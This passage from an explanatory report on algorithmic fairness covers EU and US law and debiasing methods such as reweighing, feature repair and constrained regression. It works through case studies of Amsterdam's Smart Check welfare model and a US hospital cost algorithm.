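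It is less certain whether the rule covers a constraint applied during training. Such a constraint corrects bias in the ordinary sense but does not change the data, so it falls outside van Bekkum's narrow reading. A provider could answer that the constraint mitigates a bias found in the data, and that point (g) requires "appropriate measures" without limiting them to changes to the data. This seems the better argument, especially as the finished model does not need the sensitive characteristic and the developer can delete that data after training.

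Using the sensitive characteristic at decision time is much harder to defend. An employer with separate cut-offs for ethnic groups needs to know every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it uses the model. Article 4a does not explicitly forbid this, but it allows sensitive data to be processed only "exceptionally" and requires the data to be deleted once the bias has been corrected. *Regulating AI Agents* describes a process in which developers briefly introduce sensitive data, measure or correct the bias, and then remove the data. This limit particularly affects the many methods for continuous outcomes that adjust each prediction according to the person's group.

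Article 4a also lifts only a data protection ban. Separate cut-offs for men and women involve no special category of data, but they can still be direct discrimination unless they meet the Court of Justice's strict conditions for positive action.

The permission may not cover every kind of bias either. *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that lawmakers did not intend it to. It gives the example of trade union membership, which is a special category of data but not one of the six characteristics in the directives.

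### Which bias to correct

The AI Act doesn't define bias or name a measure of it. A provider must therefore choose a measure, and that choice can determine whether a model appears to need correction.

Suppose 100 men and 100 equally able women applied to a company, and its managers hired 50 of the men and 30 of the women. A model that perfectly reproduces these decisions satisfies equalised odds, because it makes no errors measured against the hiring records. But it selects women at 60% of the rate for men, so it fails demographic parity.

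Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias preservation in machine learning*, call measures like equalised odds "bias preserving" because they use the records as a neutral standard. "Bias transforming" measures such as demographic parity compare decision rates, so someone must decide openly which inequalities the model may reproduce. Wachter and her colleagues argue that EU law aims both to stop ongoing discrimination and to achieve substantive equality, which means removing the disadvantages that some groups start with, and that measures that preserve those disadvantages fit this second aim poorly.

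The argument is strongest when the records contain someone's past judgments, as in the hiring example. It is weaker when they contain events, such as whether a borrower repaid. In that case, a model with equal error rates preserves a real difference in repayment between groups, though past inequality may have caused it.

Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, object to treating every statistical disparity as discrimination. They work mainly with UK law, which they describe as broadly the same as EU law on this subject. A lender that rejects people for using an Android phone may be unfair to poorer people, but poverty is not a protected characteristic. Even when a protected group does worse, a court has to consider whether the law covers the situation, what caused the disadvantage and whether the lender can justify it. A model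 that never receives a protected characteristic can still discriminate directly if it uses an exact proxy, such as pregnancy for sex.

Sargeant and Magnusson also separate real differences between groups from a model's mistakes. If 10% of one group and 15% of another default on loans, a model that predicts those rates shows a disparity but no error. If it predicts 10% and 20%, half of the gap comes from the model. They propose a measure called conditional estimation parity that targets the part of the gap caused by the model's error. Real differences are not always a defence, because direct discrimination is unlawful even when the protected characteristic predicts the outcome.

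The two positions are more similar than they appear. Sargeant and Magnusson want developers to ask whether a model's prediction target is legitimate, and the decisions of biased managers would be a poor target. The two positions differ mostly over how to treat accurate records of an unequal society. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell would make the developer justify reproducing the inequality, while Sargeant and Magnusson would first ask whether the law treats the difference as legitimate.

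### Testing a measure that allows for justified differences

Conditional demographic disparity is an attempt to build justification into the measure. It compares groups only among people who are alike in some respect $R$ that could justify a difference, such as qualifications. For a disadvantaged group $u$, the condition is

$$P(A=u \mid \hat{Y}=1, R=r) = P(A=u \mid \hat{Y}=0, R=r) \quad \text{for every } r.$$

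The group's share of the people selected must equal its share of the people rejected at each level of qualification. Suppose 40 men and 10 women have a degree, 10 men and 40 women do not, and an employer selects 80% of graduates and 20% of non-graduates. It selects 34 men and 16 women, so the impact ratio is 0.47. But women make up 20% of both the selected and the rejected graduates, and 80% of both the selected and the rejected non-graduates, so the conditional measure shows no disparity. That result is misleading if the job does not need a degree.

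Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, tested how this measure responds when a developer corrects for ordinary demographic parity. They used three American data sets: 7,214 criminal defendants, where the outcome was rearrest within two years; 48,842 people from the census, where it was high income; and 124,557 law school applicants, where it was admission. The justifying factors were prior convictions, education and college grades, respectively. They trained models using an in-processing method that set a minimum demographic parity ratio, and raised that minimum in steps from 0 (no constraint) to 1.

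The table compares the original records, an unconstrained model and a model with the constraint the researchers judged best. All figures are ratios, and 1 means equality.

| Outcome and characteristic | Parity: records | Parity: no constraint | Parity: constraint | Conditional: records | Conditional: no constraint | Conditional: constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest, sex | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
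| Rearrest, race | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Income, sex | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Income, race | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Admission, sex | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Admission, race | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

The constraint worked best for law school admissions by race, where both measures improved. For rearrest, it raised the parity ratio but made results less equal among people with similar criminal records. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues suggest that the constraint may have forced equal overall rates where a difference was justified, and so disadvantaged the other group. Their ratios can't confirm this because each is the smaller share divided by the larger, so they don't show which group was disadvantaged. For income, both measures improved, but accuracy fell from 80% to between 60% and 70%,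 below the 76% that would have come from predicting a low income for everybody.

The researchers chose the justifying factors and the constraint levels without legal experts, as they acknowledge, and used only one factor per data set. This matters because prior convictions may themselves reflect heavier policing of one group, and if a court rejected them as a justification, the conditional figures would be irrelevant. The results still show that correcting one measure can worsen another, so a provider can't assume that reducing disparity on one measure will satisfy a court.

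The conditional measure also needs a favourable and an unfavourable result, which a premium or a predicted cost does not have. A related condition, conditional statistical parity, adapts more easily to amounts. It requires that, among people with the same legitimate features, every group has the same average prediction.

### Technical standards

Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, should eventually provide detailed answers. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the Act. In 2023 the Commission asked for standards that include procedures for detecting and addressing bias and the potential for proxy discrimination. The standards are late, and the amending regulation gives their delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

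ISO/IEC TS 12791, an international technical specification from 2024, covers unwanted bias in both classification, which predicts categories, and regression, which predicts numbers. It describes mitigation techniques for use throughout a system's life cycle. A provider can use it as guidance, but it is not a harmonised standard, so it does not create a presumption of conformity.

Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues want the law to set a permitted margin of disparity. A claimant would have to prove discrimination unless the developer exceeded the margin, in which case the developer would have to disprove it. Lawmakers did not add such a margin in 2026.

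## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: reweighting the training data

Reweighting fits the EU's new permission to use sensitive data more easily than any other method for correcting bias. Amsterdam had already tried it on real welfare applicants with Smart Check, a model the city developed between 2019 and 2023 to select applications for investigation. The first version was biased against migrants. Reweighting the training data almost eliminated this bias in tests, but a different bias appeared once the model began processing live applications, and the city gave up the project.

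The details are public because the city released its code, documentation and several versions of the model to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the analysis, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the project's history. The city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results, but the differences did not change the main findings.

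### What the city built

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model to do the first screening, so that fewer people would be investigated and a larger share of investigations would find errors. Each year, it hoped to save €2.4 million and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

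Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to investigators. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies such as postcodes. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it and a third decided on the benefit.

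The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It admitted that the label "worth investigating" was partly a matter of opinion. The records were also unrepresentative, since more than half had that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

### Bias in the first version

The city measured bias by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms people, so every group should bear the same share of that burden. Lighthouse Reports also calculated three other measures for the first version.

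| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who deserved no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on three of the four measures. It disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the fourth, the false discovery rate, because flags against them were more likely to be mistaken.

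The city's measure equals the share of a group flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate, which for non-Dutch applicants is 53.0% × 33.3% = 17.7%. Two groups can therefore match on both the city's measure and the false discovery rate only if the model flags them equally often. If the city had cut its measure for non-Dutch applicants to 13.7% while the model still flagged 53% of them, the false discovery rate would have been 26% for non-Dutch applicants and 40% for Dutch applicants.

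In May 2022 the city ran the model on about a year's worth of earlier applications. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women.

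### How reweighing works

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people whom investigators had found worth investigating, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among people whom investigators had found not worth investigating, it did the reverse.

A method called reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders published in 2012, produces the same pattern. For a person in group $a$ with label $y$, the weight is

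$$W(a,y) = \frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a,y)}.$$

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have this combination if group and label were unrelated, and the bottom is the share that actually has it. A combination that is rarer than expected gets a weight above 1.

Suppose a city has records on 50 non-Western and 50 Western applicants, and investigators labelled 30 of the non-Western applicants and 10 of the Western applicants as worth investigating. Each of the 30 records gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 0.67, where 0.5 is the share of all applicants who are non-Western, 0.4 is the share labelled as worth investigating, and 0.3 is the share who are both.

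| Group and label | Records | Expected if unrelated | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 30 | 20 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 20 | 30 | 1.50 | 30 |
| Western, worth investigating | 10 | 20 | 2.00 | 20 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 30 |

During training, a mistake on a record with a weight of 2 counts twice. In the weighted data, 40% of each group is labeled worth investigating, even though the labels haven't changed.

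The weights remove the link between group and label, but not the links between group and the model's features. If non-Western applicants tend to have more registered addresses, the model can still treat them differently because of that feature. Reweighting also makes the model depend heavily on a few people, since the ten Western applicants with a weight of 2 now count as much as the 30 non-Western applicants with the same label. It also can't correct labels that were wrong to begin with, which is a reason to consider predicting something else.

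In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) compared Kamiran and Calders's weights with equal weights on 11 other data sets and found no significant improvement on either of two fairness measures. Weights that a search algorithm found by trial and error did better, particularly for demographic parity, but such a search is closer to in-processing. The researchers trained each model 1,000 times per trial and scored the best combinations of accuracy and fairness, so reweighing may still help a developer who trains only one model.

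### The live pilot

Reweighting the training data seemed to work at first. The model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

But the city had corrected only for nationality. The first version had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened this gap. Reweighting also widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against migrant women. In March 2022, the city's Participation Council, which includes people on benefits, had asked the city to stop, arguing that screening everybody with an algorithm was disproportionate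 because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The pilot took place in 2023, from April to July according to the city and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. Smart Check processed nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project, which had cost about €500,000 plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

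The model flagged too many applications because it learned from data in which half the cases were positive, and such a model overestimates risk where positives are rare. If 7% of real applications deserve investigation and nothing else differs, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a chance of only about 9%. Lighthouse Reports concluded that a higher cut-off would have solved the problem of excess flags.

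The reversed bias is harder to explain. The people who applied in 2023 may have differed from earlier applicants in ways that affected the model's predictions. Chance may also have contributed. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women and 10% of the men. Even if the model treated men and women alike, a gap that large would arise about one time in six. If the figures were 24.4% and 20%, a gap as large as theirs would arise about one time in thirty.

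Bias remained after the pilot ended, because the city went back to caseworkers, who had shown the same bias against women and Dutch applicants. It is unclear whether they were better or worse than the reweighted model, because the model replaced their screening during the pilot, so there is no direct comparison. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but has postponed it several times. Its register entry, last updated in September 2025, still includes the pre-pilot claim that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics.

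### Repairing the features

The other classic pre-processing method changes the features and leaves the labels and weights alone. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) first test whether someone could guess a person's group from the other data. They average the error rates for the two groups, so 50% is no better than chance. If a model selects 40% of the disadvantaged group and fails the four-fifths rule, someone could guess people's group from its decisions alone with an average error of 45% or less. So if no method can guess the group that well from the features, no model that uses them can select 40% of the disadvantaged group and fail the rule.

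When the group is too easy to guess, the developer repairs each feature so that it has the same distribution in every group. A person keeps their rank within their own group but receives a new value, the median of the values that people of that rank have in the different groups. With two groups, this is the midpoint. If $F_a$ gives the share of group $a$ at or below a value $x$, the repaired value is

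$$\bar{x} = \operatorname{median}_b\, F_b^{-1}\big(F_a(x)\big).$$

Suppose three applicants in group A have assets of €1,000, €2,000 and €6,000, and three in group B have €0, €1,000 and €2,000. After repair, both groups have €500, €1,500 and €4,000. Assets no longer indicate a person's group, but they still indicate who is richer within it. If this reduces accuracy too much, a developer can move each value only part of the way towards its repaired value.

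Repairing features one at a time can miss information in their combination. Two features may each have the same distribution in both groups, yet rise together in one group and move in opposite directions in the other. A model can learn to use that difference to tell the groups apart.

Repairing the data also creates a legal problem when the city applies the model to a new applicant. Someone with €2,000 in assets gets a repaired value of €1,500 if they belong to group A and €4,000 if they belong to group B. The city would therefore have to ask for the applicant's group, and the repair would face the same objection of direct discrimination as separate cut-offs. If the city skipped the repair for new applicants, their data would not match the training data, and the model could again treat the groups unequally.

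*Repairing without Retraining* (2019) proposes a related method for a model that has already been trained. It changes only the disadvantaged group's features before the model scores them, so it also requires each person's group at decision time. Reweighing doesn't, because the weights are used only during training.

AI Fairness 360, a free software library, includes both reweighing and Feldman and colleagues' repair. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) studied how programmers use such libraries in projects shared on GitHub. In projects with a real-world purpose, pre-processing made up about 38% of the bias mitigation, in-processing 45% and post-processing 17%.

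### Weights for amounts

Reweighing counts how many records have each combination of group and label. This fails if the label is an amount, such as how many euros the city overpaid. With 100 applicants and 100 different amounts, each amount occurs once, so $P(y)$ and $P(a,y)$ are both 1/100 and the formula reduces to $P(a)$. Everyone in a group then gets the same weight, and if the groups are equal in size, the weights have no effect.

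Sorting the amounts into brackets would make counting possible again, but the weights would depend on where the developer drew the lines. *FairReweighing* (Xi and Yu, 2025) instead estimates how densely the records cluster around each amount. One version of the method counts the records within a fixed distance. Suppose groups A and B have 50 people each, and 16 of the 100 received overpayments of between €900 and €1,100, 12 from A and four from B. A member of A at €1,000 gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.67, and a member of B gets 2. These are the same weights as before, but the range is now centred on each person's own amount. The other version places a small bell curve over every record and adds the curves together, so that closer records count for more. Both versions also work for numerical characteristics, such as age.

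Xi and Yu aim for separation, a general form of equalised odds. It requires that, among people with the same actual outcome, predictions do not depend on the group. They tested the method by predicting the first-year grades of 22,407 American law students and the crime rates of 1,994 American communities. They compared Black students with white students, and mostly white communities with others. They trained a simple linear model on half of each data set and tested it on the other half, repeating this 20 times. In the table, a separation ratio of 1 is ideal, and "explained" is the share of the variation in outcomes that the model accounts for.

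| Method | Grades: ratio | Grades: explained | Crime: ratio | Crime: explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.24 | 53% | 1.58 | 63% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 1.10 | 52% | 1.13 | 55% |
| FairReweighing, fixed distance | 1.03 | 54% | 1.10 | 56% |
| FairReweighing, bell curves | 1.04 | 52% | 1.11 | 57% |

FairReweighing came closest to separation in both cases. It reduced accuracy almost not at all for grades but noticeably for crime rates. The comparison somewhat favours FairReweighing because, as Xi and Yu acknowledge, none of the other methods they tested was designed for separation. Agarwal and colleagues designed theirs for demographic parity.

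They also prove that the method achieves separation on the training data if the other features do not depend on the group among people with the same outcome. This is a strong assumption, because it rules out many of the proxies that make correction necessary. If it holds, a model that never receives the person's group satisfies separation without any weights. This makes the proof useful mainly for models that receive the group, as the one in it does. A public authority would have trouble defending such a model. For a model like Smart Check, only testing can show whether the weights help.

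Good test results may not hold for new applicants. Xi and Yu split each data set at random, so the people in the test half resembled those in the training half. Amsterdam could not be sure that the people who would apply in 2023 would resemble those in its training data.

### What equality law required

Several equality rules applied to the city. Article 1 of the Dutch constitution forbids discrimination on any ground. The General Equal Treatment Act forbids direct and indirect racial discrimination in social security and social benefits, as does the EU's Race Equality Directive. The directive does not cover differences in treatment based on nationality, but the European Convention on Human Rights does, and the European Court of Human Rights requires very weighty reasons for a difference based solely on nationality or sex. Amnesty International's *Etnisch profileren is overheidsbreed probleem*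 (2025) argues that race may play no part in selecting people for government checks, even in combination with other factors, and that nationality also calls for strict scrutiny.

Reweighting is fairly defensible against a claim of direct discrimination. The city used nationality to set the weights, but nationality was not an input to Smart Check, so applicants with the same 15 features got the same score whatever their nationality. A Dutch applicant flagged only because of the reweighting could still object to the purpose of the weights, but would find it hard to show less favourable treatment. To set the weights, the city needed to know the nationality of the people in its training records. Nationality is not in itself a special category of data, but dividing people into Western and non-Western comes close to classifying them by ethnic origin, which is.

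Indirect discrimination was the greater risk, because it depends on how a model affects the people it is used on. If Smart Check had continued, women could have pointed to the 22% gap in the pilot, and the city would have had to justify it. Paying benefits correctly is a legitimate aim, but the model flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding errors. The city would therefore have struggled to show that using it was appropriate to that aim, let alone necessary. The good results from before the pilot would have helped little, since they concerned different applicants.

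## A hospital algorithm that predicted cost: changing the target and constraining the regression

Reweighting, the method Amsterdam used, can't help when the label itself is the problem, as it was in an American algorithm for finding patients who needed extra care. The algorithm ranked patients by how much it predicted they would cost. Because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, it ranked Black patients too low. Changing what the algorithm predicted removed most of the bias and didn't require patients' race as an input.

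Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues described the case in 2019 in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Their figures come from records from 2013 to 2015 and describe the product as it was then. The maker later used its own data to confirm the bias and began working with the researchers on a better version.

### From a predicted cost to a place in the programme

Many American health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates at the time, such tools scored about 200 million Americans a year.

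The algorithm in the study used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs, together with age and sex, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its maker deliberately left out race.

The model predicted a continuous outcome, but the hospital had to decide whom to enrol, so it applied two percentile cut-offs. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th. A percentile cut-off depends only on the order of the patients, so a correction has to change the ranking to have any effect. Doubling every prediction, for example, would have left the same people qualifying.

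Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings showed that Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores, so the gap is unlikely to come only from how doctors record diagnoses.

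To estimate how many places were at stake, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model is unlikely to achieve that, because the simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which a model can't know in advance, and it never replaced a healthier white patient with a sicker white one.

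### Why the algorithm looked fair

A common check on a score is calibration, which means that people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. With $R$ for the score, $Y$ for the outcome and $A$ for the group, the condition is

$$E[Y \mid R=r, A=a] = E[Y \mid R=r, A=b] \quad \text{for every } r.$$

The algorithm came close to meeting this condition for cost but failed it for health. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

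Both results are possible because the same illness led to less spending on Black patients. Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year among people with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less among people with the same specific conditions. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that spending is lower because poverty makes it harder to reach a doctor, even with insurance, and because bias and mistrust affect how Black patients and the health system interact. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

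Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending a year on a white patient but only $1,500 on a Black patient, and the cut-off is $6,000.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Cost | Qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3 | $6,000 | Yes |
| Black | 3 | $4,500 | No |
| Black | 4 | $6,000 | Yes |

More accurate cost predictions would not have solved the problem. Even if a model predicted these costs perfectly, and was therefore calibrated on cost, a Black patient would still need a fourth condition to qualify.

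Comparing selection rates would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so they qualified about 1.6 times as often as white patients. The impact ratio for white patients was about 0.63, which fails the four-fifths rule. An auditor applying New York's formula for selection tools would have reported a disparity against white patients. But Black patients in this sample were considerably sicker, averaging 1.90 chronic conditions compared with 1.20 for white patients, and should have qualified even more often than they did.

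Doctors corrected very little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random from each score level, 18.3% would have been Black, and chance could easily explain the difference. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

### Training on a different target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same data, again without race. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost, which comes from emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The researchers trained the models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. For the highest-scoring 3% of patients under each model, the table shows how much of each outcome they accounted for and how many were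 Black.

| Target | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share. The drawback was that the model found fewer of the most expensive patients.

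Each model predicted its own target best, so comparing their accuracy doesn't show which target is right. To choose one, someone has to decide what the programme is for. The maker had reasons to choose cost. The programme was partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. But evidence suggests care management mainly prevents sudden deteriorations in health and doesn't reduce costs overall. If so, illness or avoidable cost is a better target than total cost.

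The maker repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The maker and the researchers then changed the target to an index that combined health with cost, keeping the same data and training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. We would expect some of this reduction because they measured the improvement by health, which they had just added to the target.

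The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect target, because it depends on diagnoses, and people who seldom see a doctor get fewer of them. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the new models still underestimate their needs, though probably by less than before.

### When cost is the right target

Some models do need to predict cost. In several US markets, including the one the Affordable Care Act created for individual policies, insurers receive payments that depend on how ill their customers are. In a process called risk adjustment, a formula predicts each customer's spending from age, sex and diagnoses. If the formula predicts too little spending for a group, insurers lose money on its members and have a reason to deter them from enrolling, for example by covering fewer of the medicines they need.

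Zink and Rose (2019), in *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*, tried to correct such a formula for people with mental health or substance use disorders. Their care cost $11,520 a year on average, against $5,880 for everyone else, so demographic parity would make little sense. Zink and Rose instead wanted the average error for the group to be close to zero.

Their data covered 100,000 people with private insurance, aged 21 to 63. The formula used age, sex and 62 health conditions from 2015 to predict spending in 2016. Ordinary regression chooses the coefficients $\theta$ that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. A constrained regression does the same, but considers only coefficients that get the group's average right:

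$$\min_\theta \sum_k (Y_k - \theta X_k)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \theta X_i = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} Y_i.$$

Here $Y_k$ is person $k$'s actual spending, $X_k$ is the data on that person, and $g$ is the group, with $n_g$ members. Constraints for classification models usually limit gaps in selection or error rates instead.

Zink and Rose also proposed a softer version, which replaces the constraint with a penalty for underpaying the group:

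$$\min_\theta \sum_k (Y_k - \theta X_k)^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}(Y_i - \theta X_i).$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to the underpayment. The penalty isn't squared, so it becomes negative once the formula overpays the group. A very large $\lambda$ therefore rewards overpayment. The table shows the results with $\lambda$ at 10,000. When Zink and Rose raised it to 30,000, the formula greatly overpaid the group and explained only 9% of the variation in spending.

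| Method | Variation explained | Average error, group | Average error, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.9% | −$1,872 | +$293 |
| Penalty | 12.5% | −$232 | +$34 |
| Constraint | 12.4% | −$46 | +$4 |

The constraint removed 98% of the underpayment and lowered the share of variation that the formula explained by half a percentage point. An underpayment of $46 remained because Zink and Rose tested each formula on people whose data they had not used to fit it. The extra money for the group came from everyone else, whose predicted spending fell by about $289 per person.

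The constraint corrects the group's average, however, not the predictions for individuals. The uncorrected formula explained only about 13% of the variation, so those predictions were often far off, and they still are with the constraint. The group made up 13.8% of the sample, but the standard condition categories would have identified only 2.6% of the sample as having such a disorder. The formula therefore has no mental health variable for most of the group, and the constraint acts largely by changing the coefficients for the few diagnoses it does include. The coefficient for schizophrenia, for example, rose by 180%. Insurers might now receive too much for people with schizophrenia and still too little for people with milder disorders.

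The loss of accuracy can also be much larger. In one set of simulations, with samples of 1,000 people and a formula that lacked some relevant variables, the constraint reduced the variation explained from 10.4% to −8.8%. A negative figure means that predicting the average for everyone would have been more accurate.

This constraint would have done little for the hospital's Black patients. The algorithm predicted cost about equally accurately for both races, so requiring equal average errors would have left the ranking almost unchanged. A constraint can't correct a poor choice of target because it only corrects errors in predicting that target for a group. Zink and Rose acknowledge that their measures assume the recorded outcome is unbiased.

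Developers can also change the target when the outcome is an amount of money. Zink and Rose describe a study by Bergquist and colleagues, who moved money to underpaid groups in the spending records before training. The model then learned to predict what insurers ought to spend instead of what they had spent. Doing this for people with mental health and substance use disorders also helped most of the other groups examined, though it slightly hurt people with heart disease. The difficulty is that someone has to decide how much spending would have been right.

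### What federal law requires of hospitals

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under it that covers "patient care decision support tools". The rule binds any provider that receives Medicare payments (DLA Piper, 2024). According to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, the tools include those for screening and risk assessment, so the hospital's algorithm would very probably count, but a formula for paying insurers probably would not. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* says that many tools fall outside the definition, and that HHS asked for comments on whether to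 add tools that don't directly affect patient care.

The provision on these tools, *45 C.F.R. § 92.210*, generally bans discriminating through their use. It also requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure a protected characteristic, and to make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination from each one. The provision took effect on 1 May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025). HHS explained in a letter to providers that the rule doesn't prescribe particular steps for identifying the risk.

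The duty to identify tools is poorly suited to this algorithm, because race was not an input and the bias came from the target. A hospital would have to examine the algorithm only because it used age and sex. Once the hospital had identified it, the duty to mitigate would cover discrimination "resulting from the tool's use", which is broad enough to include race. If the maker removed age and sex, neither duty would apply, and any remaining racial bias would be subject only to the general ban.

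In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that dealt with gender identity, but the other provisions, including this one, remain in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). HHS announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections for race, age and disability.

A month later, HHS changed its rules under a different statute, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. HHS's regulations had also prohibited practices with a discriminatory effect. On 23 July 2026 HHS announced that it was ending this disparate impact liability immediately, arguing that it went beyond the statute and encouraged "racial balancing". HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. The Justice Department had removed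 similar provisions from its regulations in December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). A commentary from the Milbank Memorial Fund objects that Title VI prohibits "discrimination" without limiting the word to intentional acts.

The change matters more here than the similar retreat in employment law, because employees can still bring disparate impact claims themselves, but patients can't do so under Title VI. LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people, explains that the Supreme Court ruled out such private claims in *Alexander v. Sandoval* in 2001, which left enforcement to the government. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* notes that state and local law may still impose obligations.

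LeadingAge also stresses that HHS changed only its Title VI regulations and left the text of the Section 1557 rule unchanged. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, and HHS or a court could now interpret that ban in Section 1557 just as narrowly. A hospital that kept using a cost-based algorithm would therefore face little risk under Title VI, but its risk under Section 1557 would be uncertain.

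### Defending the choice of target

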